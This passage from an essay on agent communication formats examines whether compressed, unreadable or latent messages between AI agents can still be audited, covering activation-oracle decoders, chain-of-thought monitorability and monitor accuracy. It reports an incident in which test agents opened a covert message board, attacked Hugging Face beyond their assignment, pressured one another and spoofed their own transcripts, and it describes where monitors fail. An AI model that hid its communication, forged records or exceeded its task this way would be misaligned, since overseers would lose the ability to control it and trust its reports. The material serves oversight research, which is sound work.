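The design limits the saving further. The sending agent writes its message before a separate program compresses it, so its model may write as much as before. The receiving agent's model doesn't read the compact version, because a decoder first expands the abbreviations and restores missing fields.

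Another part of the draft could help more, by giving later agents less to read. When an agent finishes a task or hands it over, the system replaces the accumulated text with a summary of at most 100 tokens and moves the full record to outside storage. Benzing reports that a five-agent process went from 8,500 tokens to 1,800, but doesn't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the notation. He acknowledges an "opacity risk", because people find compact messages harder to audit, and recommends a debugging mode that also logs a readable version.

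The draft *Agent Action Compression Protocol (AACP) Version 1.4* turns instructions between agents into typed packets that a program can check before sending and store as an audit record. Another draft on the IETF's list gives agent messages a fixed 64-bit binary header, which would shrink the message's envelope but not reduce its token count.

### BabelTele

In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to rewrite a text as briefly as possible for another model, even if a person could not follow it. The results, which they call BabelTele, mix words from several languages with abbreviations, emojis and mathematical signs. BabelTele consists of printable characters, so it counts as a text format, but a person who opens it in an editor may understand very little.

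To test this, the researchers paid university students to answer multiple-choice questions about ten long passages. The students did worse with the BabelTele versions than with the originals, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. In the main result, BabelTele kept 99.5% of the meaning in 27.9% of the length.

Results varied much more when one model read what another had written. This table shows how DeepSeek's model did on a set of 214 questions about long passages, depending on which model had compressed them:

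| Compressed by | Correct answers | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| none (original text) | 94.4% | 473 |
| Claude | 90.2% | 628 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 773 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 1,613 |
| Kimi | 69.6% | 2,493 |

Reasoning tokens are the ones a model writes while working out its answer. DeepSeek's model wrote about 2,000 more of them with Kimi's shorter version than with the original, which would take another 20 seconds at 100 tokens a second. Reasoning tokens are output tokens, which cost more than input tokens, so a shorter message can make the whole exchange slower and more expensive. In some other pairings, the model reading the shorter version reasoned less than it did with the original. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary summaries often lengthened the reasoning too.

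Pairs of agents then used BabelTele to work together. Two copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro exchanged 39% fewer tokens and scored 96.6% as well as they had with normal messages. Gemini paired with GPT-5.4 exchanged 44% fewer tokens and scored 99.7% as well. The token counts cover only what the agents sent each other, so longer reasoning could have offset part of the reduction.

Some of the benefit comes simply from brevity, as it probably does with ACCP. On a test of long-term memory, the researchers compared BabelTele with a normal, readable summary:

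| Version | Tokens per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,820 | 64.8% |
| Readable summary | 1,366 | 61.1% |
| BabelTele | 1,382 | 62.5% |

Both shorter versions halved the number of tokens, and accuracy was about one and a half percentage points higher with the unreadable one than with the readable one. But BabelTele held up better than summaries under very heavy compression, so its advantage may be greater when space is extremely limited.

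BabelTele is also harder for a person to decode reliably than a binary message. Anyone with the right schema can decode a Protocol Buffers message correctly every time. BabelTele has no codebook, so a reader has to ask a model for a translation, and the table shows that a model can misread the compressed text or leave out details lost in compression.

### Latent messages

A latent message carries a model's internal values instead of words. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, one agent sends its model's final hidden states, and the other agent's model takes them as input. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead had agents built on the same model share its working memory, which is the set of values the model stores for earlier tokens and uses to produce the next one. The agents also did their intermediate reasoning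 in hidden states instead of words. Compared with agents that exchanged text, they produced 71–84% fewer output tokens, finished about four times as fast, and were up to 14.6% more accurate. The messages are even larger than in the calculation above. An eight-billion-parameter model such as Qwen3-8B stores about 147 kilobytes of working memory per token, so 500 tokens fill 74 megabytes and take 0.6 seconds to send over a 1-gigabit link. That is still much less than 5 seconds, but sending them over a 10-megabit connection would take a minute.

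### What is in use

Companies use MCP and A2A in real products, though nobody seems to have published how many messages these protocols carry or how many A2A users choose gRPC over JSON. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* includes Agora among nine actively maintained open-source protocols with demonstrable adoption, but Agora's measured savings come from demonstrations. ACCP is an expired proposal, and the results for BabelTele and latent messages come from research experiments.

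BabelTele would be the easiest of these to adopt because it needs only a different prompt and works with commercial models through their ordinary interfaces. An A2A message can carry it in the field that now holds an English sentence, so a company could switch without changing its protocol or telling anyone, and software that checks the format would still accept every message.

Latent messages face more obstacles. Companies that sell access to their models generally don't let customers read hidden states or feed them back in, so for now the technique mostly suits organizations that run their own models. MCP also requires messages to be text, so developers would have to encode the hidden states as text, which would increase 4.1 megabytes of data to about 5.5. Neither obstacle applies within one company's data centre, where the same team controls the models at both ends. Protocol Buffers also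 first replaced JSON within companies' own data centres.

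## Does the comparison hold for AI agents?

Latent messages could spread inside company data centres for the same reasons that Protocol Buffers did. People built tools for reading HTTP/2, but similar tools may not follow for latent messages. A browser can display HTTP/2's headers because a published standard gives the meaning of every byte, and nobody has written such a standard for the numbers in a hidden state.

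### Telegrams, mathematics and machine code

Zhu and colleagues, who developed BabelTele, compare it with the language of telegrams, mathematical notation and program code, which all give up fluent prose for efficiency. But people worked out the rules for those, and anyone can learn them, whereas BabelTele has no fixed rules because the model makes up its abbreviations as it writes.

Marro and colleagues describe Agora as much closer to ordinary Internet protocols. They note that the published descriptions of most existing protocols could serve as Agora protocol documents.

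Latent messages have more in common with compiled programs. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, such as these six bytes:

```
b8 96 00 00 00 c3
```

A disassembler translates them into assembly language, a readable notation for the same instructions:

```
mov eax, 150
ret
```

This puts 150 in a storage slot called eax and returns to the program that called it. The translation is exact because the processor's maker publishes the meaning of every instruction. The bytes don't show that 150 was Ada's id, but the source code does, and the programmer still has it. A latent message usually has no source code, because the agent's model computes the numbers directly, without first writing a sentence that somebody could keep. The exception is when the agent is passing on a text it has read.

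There is still a good case for expecting readable views to follow. Pablo objected to binary headers in 2013, when few developers had tools for them, and browsers now list the headers of every HTTP version in the same way. A company that runs both agents already has every number they exchange, so it doesn't have to look for keys or schemas. The reading tool could itself be a language model, so an investigator could ask, "Does this message contain a customer's password?" without knowing which field to look at. For many purposes that would be more convenient than Wireshark.

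The argument against the comparison is that Wireshark can rely on exact definitions, while a decoder of hidden states cannot. In the HTTP/2 frame that requested example.com's home page, the fifth byte was 05, which the standard defines as two flags. If two tools decode that byte differently, one of them has a bug, and the standard can be used to find out which. A hidden state may contain 4,096 numbers, and no document defines what each one means. Training adjusted them all together, one concept may involve hundreds of them, and a different model uses them differently. If two decoders give different readings of a latent message, there may be no correct reading to check them against.

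### Who saves and who loses

The economic side of the comparison needs no such caution. Often one company runs the agents at both ends and pays for the computing, so it keeps the savings from a faster format and can switch without asking anyone, as LinkedIn did. If one of its agents refuses a customer a refund after consulting another agent, a latent message saves the customer at most a few seconds. In exchange, the customer and any regulator who looks into the case lose the sentences that might have explained the refusal. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

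The same conflict has come up over the reasoning that models write for themselves. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes safety researchers' concern that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He also co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models. The European Union's code of practice has developers report this to its AI Office.

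Such a report is weaker than CME's audit rule, which gives investigators the orders themselves in readable form. The AI Office learns how well a company can follow its model's reasoning, but doesn't receive the reasoning. Still, some obligation is probably necessary, because few companies have been willing to provide even the spin bit, a single readable bit for someone else's benefit.

### How a decoder of hidden states works

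Nobody has defined what a hidden state means, so a decoder has to learn it from examples. LatentQA, a 2024 method, trains a language model to answer questions in ordinary English about a model's internal values, known as activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues gave such decoders much more varied training and tested them on tasks unlike any in that training.

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and every layer produces a new hidden state. An activation oracle reads these states as follows:

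1. The investigator runs the model under study on some text and copies the hidden states from one layer.
2. The investigator writes a question for the oracle, with a question mark as a placeholder for each copied state, such as `Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?`
3. While the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds the copied states to the oracle's own hidden states at the three placeholders.
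4. The oracle writes its answer in words.

The third step uses this formula:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own hidden state at a placeholder, v is the copied hidden state, and h′ is the result. The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. In an example with only two numbers in each list, h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), which has length 20. The formula shrinks v to length 5, giving (0, 5), and adds it to h to get (3, 9).

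If v had been (0, 40), the result would also have been (3, 9), so the oracle receives the direction of the copied state but not its length. A Protocol Buffers decoder that returned the same value for 20 and 40 would be useless. The loss probably matters less here, because language models usually rescale these lists themselves before using them, but the oracle still doesn't start from an exact copy.

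The oracle begins as a copy of the model under study, so its internal values already work in a similar way. Karvonen and colleagues then trained it on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answered questions about instructions given to the model, such as what tone to adopt. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose states it saw. Any text can supply examples of this last kind, so nobody has to write the answers.

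Training took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with eight billion parameters, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion. A company that runs its own agents could easily afford this. The cost of building tools, which worried the HTTP working group, is therefore a weak objection to latent messages.

### How often the decoders are wrong

The hardest of Karvonen and colleagues' tests used 20 models that other researchers had trained to play a guessing game. Each model gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle was given hidden states from conversations in which the word didn't appear, and had to name the word. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. In another test, a model received an encoded instruction and followed it without revealing it. The oracle identified the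 instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method.

So the oracle was wrong about four times in five on the first test and two times in five on the second. These models were trained to keep secrets, and an oracle may do better with ordinary messages. But an auditor will probably care most about messages that someone wanted to hide. Karvonen and colleagues also wrote two questions for each test and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the answers can't choose a question this way.

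Even a correct answer can be hard to interpret. If an oracle reports that a film review is positive, it may have picked up the model's own assessment, or it may have reconstructed the words "a wonderful film" from the hidden states and judged them itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that the second possibility makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle that only reconstructs the text can score as well as one that reads the model's assessment. If a latent message never existed as text, the oracle would have no text to reconstruct, so a good score on such a test might not show that it can interpret latent messages.

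The paper recommends several improvements, including using hidden states from more than one layer and training on text the model wrote itself. Later researchers have adopted some of these. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an oracle that receives hidden states from every layer. But the oracle reads at most 2,048 tokens of a transcript at a time, so it would need nearly 500 readings to answer one question about a million-token transcript.

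Vagueness is another common fault. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers published oracles gave on safety tasks were too generic to check. An answer such as "the text concerns a technical matter" would be true of many messages. The paper also cites research in which a language model's written confidence gave almost no information about whether its answer was correct, and reports the same problem in some oracles. Asking an oracle the same question several times and keeping only the answers that agree often enough reduces invented answers, but it can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time.

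The wording of a question can also affect an oracle's answer, which is not a concern when decoding packets with Wireshark. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in real use. It presented the two options in both orders and averaged the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option it read last.

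An oracle may also miss one subject while it works well on others. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines such blind spots, which can appear after further training. The paper distinguishes between information that is present in a hidden state and information that the oracle can put into words. An auditor who gets no answer about bribery, for example, can't tell whether the message didn't mention it or the oracle couldn't express it. This would be a particular problem if the company under investigation had also trained the oracle. A company could hand over a false .proto file, but an auditor can read the file and compare it with the program. An oracle is harder to check because the results of its training are stored in millions of numbers.

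All these tests used hidden states from models processing text. Agents that exchange latent messages may produce hidden states unlike any in an oracle's training data, especially if developers trained them to communicate this way. Error rates on real latent messages could therefore be higher than the published ones.

### Readable text and the reasons behind it

Keeping messages in text avoids the need for an oracle, but it doesn't make an agent as predictable as a web server. A server handles requests by fixed rules, so when two servers treated a misplaced space differently, Kettle could explain the attack from the request and how each program parsed it. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and the text it writes may leave out what most influenced that behaviour.

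The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested whether models would cheat by exploiting the way a task was set up. Every model tested tried to. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and often hadn't mentioned it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps and at controlling what their reasoning contains. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to solve problems without written steps mainly to better prediction of text in a model's early training. Control over reasoning can increase when a model learns from rewards or from text that other models wrote. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how well people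 can monitor a model, but conclude that monitoring through written reasoning will get harder as models become more capable.

Models' ability to solve tasks without written reasoning has grown quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra, working this way, can probably solve tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had expected that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

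AISI has seen a similar decline. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) set out how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. By December, after further tests of unreleased models, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. Models may be getting safer overall even as they get harder to monitor, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios.

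Developers can also reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with models whose written reasoning had become uninformative, in some cases because training had rewarded short reasoning or evading a monitor. Further training substantially restored what a monitor could learn from their reasoning. The method didn't use feedback from any monitor, so the models had no particular monitor to learn to evade. It also helped with ordinary models. Companies may not use such training, however, because shorter reasoning costs less.

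For some questions, hidden states are a better source than text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a hint to a question and tried to detect whether the model had relied on it. To check their detectors, they also ran each question without the hint and compared the results. The most consistent detector was a probe, a small program trained to find one kind of signal in hidden states. It worked whether the model reasoned in words or in latent form. However, a probe detects only what its designers chose in advance, so reading text can still reveal things that nobody thought to look for.

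A model can reach a conclusion without writing its reasons in its chain of thought, but when it sends text to another agent, that text is all the other agent receives. Unless the agents use a hidden code, anyone who reads the message therefore sees everything that passed between them, even if the sender's motives remain unclear. With a latent message, the reader may not know the contents either.

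Even when an Agora message has fixed fields, its format doesn't determine how the receiver processes it. Marro and colleagues let each agent decide whether to handle the message with a program or a language model, and the two sides can choose differently. An agent might use twenty lines of code to answer a request for London's weather one day and a model to answer an identical request the next, but only the code would follow fixed rules.

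### What investigators learned from an agents' message board

The best evidence on the value of readable agent messages comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone, but many found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers could establish in six days at OpenAI's offices.

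The agents wrote their messages as the names of folders in a shared store of software packages. They started each name with "zz" because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages first. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. One message about a technique for falsifying records included the question `CAN_THIS_FAKE_FLAG_TOOL_OUTPUT`. An outsider can read it without a decoder but needs some background to understand it.

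Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of encoded files. The investigators reassembled these into about 6,000 files, and they also recovered about 63,000 ordinary messages. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had thought and done, and they matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them to reconstruct how the work spread. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed those tasks on. Some agents took on the job of persuading others to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the group.

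METR also concluded from the text that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, because many were already convinced that their task was impossible. Without the text, the obvious guess would be that they broke in to steal answers. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, and they joined it anyway. This is a strong reason to keep such text, even if models sometimes leave their reasons out.

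The messages were readable but not always clear. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A schema would have prevented that mistake by marking the word as a sender. But because the messages were text, the investigators could correct it by reading more of them.

Some of what the investigators wanted to know wasn't in the records:

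- Agents had also communicated elsewhere, although OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of their unapproved traffic through the package store went over this board.
- Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset.
- A large share of the agents stopped at once early on July 12, and METR couldn't find out why.
- The agents seemed to assume that the scoring system wouldn't look at their reasoning. The transcripts showed the assumption but not where it came from, and METR could only suggest possible causes.

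Some records were also false. The agents had worked out how to replace part of the system that carried out their commands, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run `echo REAL; sleep`, which should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small and obvious tests, but more skilful changes would have been harder to notice. The Linux journal is designed to prevent such forgery by taking certain fields from the operating system instead of the program. But these agents had taken over part of the system that produced the record, which neither a text nor a binary format would have prevented.

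METR depended on OpenAI for all of this material. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that it noted any important omissions. An outsider who captured traffic between the agents' machines without OpenAI's help would probably have learned much less.

Latent messages would have left the investigators much worse off. The most reliable way to study such a message may be to give it to the receiving model again and see what the model does. Because the message is a list of numbers, the investigator can use an exact copy without translating it, but needs the same model. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that METR couldn't use, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access after the incident. Without the model, the messages were still useful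 only because they were in words.

### When models do the reading

Tarreau argued for binary partly because people read only about one HTTP request in a billion. Language models weaken that argument because they can read nearly everything. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical for one advanced AI agent to check another's actions and written reasoning.

Some of METR's transcripts ran to many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, reading all 1,300 at 250 words a minute would have taken a person more than 30 years of full-time work. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and by the final visit OpenAI allowed it to process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, the model could process 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes.

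The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. That comes to roughly $300 per transcript, including repeated readings and other experiments. A person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so the model cost around $6 for each hour of human reading it replaced. This is cheap for an investigation of a serious incident, but a company with millions of ordinary agent conversations a day couldn't spend $300 on each.

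Routine checks can use far fewer tokens. In the earlier example, five agents wrote 2,500 tokens and read 5,000. A monitor that read each message once would add 2,500 tokens, increasing the total by a third, which would be noticeable but not prohibitive.

Reliability is a bigger problem. METR's reading agents missed a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the reading agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Results also depended on the definition the models used. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their transcripts by a strict count, and around 50% qualified under looser counts that included other ways of tampering with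 the scoring.

The investigation also had a potential conflict of interest, because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the attack, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

For narrower questions, researchers can measure a monitor's accuracy. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1.

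A monitor with a high score can still raise many false alarms. Suppose agents send a million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and clears 99% of the rest. It scores 0.89, but it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day and 90 correct warnings, so more than 99% of its warnings are wrong.

This is probably why companies use several stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Probes first check the models' activations, then a model reviews cases, an agent investigates further, and people handle what remains. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Because the probes read activations, they could in principle keep working if agents stopped using text, but the later stages would lose most of what they read. AISI's *Technical primer*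 (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

Models could also detect when agents have stopped writing in ordinary language. Zhu and colleagues used eight language models to measure the perplexity of BabelTele, which rises as a text becomes harder to predict. Perplexity was 14 to 22 times as high for BabelTele as for the original passages, while readable summaries scored about the same as the originals. A company could scan its agents' messages for high perplexity at little cost. But encoded files and long identifiers would also be flagged, so most of the alarms on a message board like the one at OpenAI would be false.

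Even if models do most of the reading, and a capable model can often read BabelTele, people still need to understand the messages so that they can check the models. METR's researchers could open a transcript and compare it with their reading agent's report, though they often lacked the time or the context to do it properly. If the agents had exchanged hidden states, the researchers could only have compared one model's interpretation with another's.
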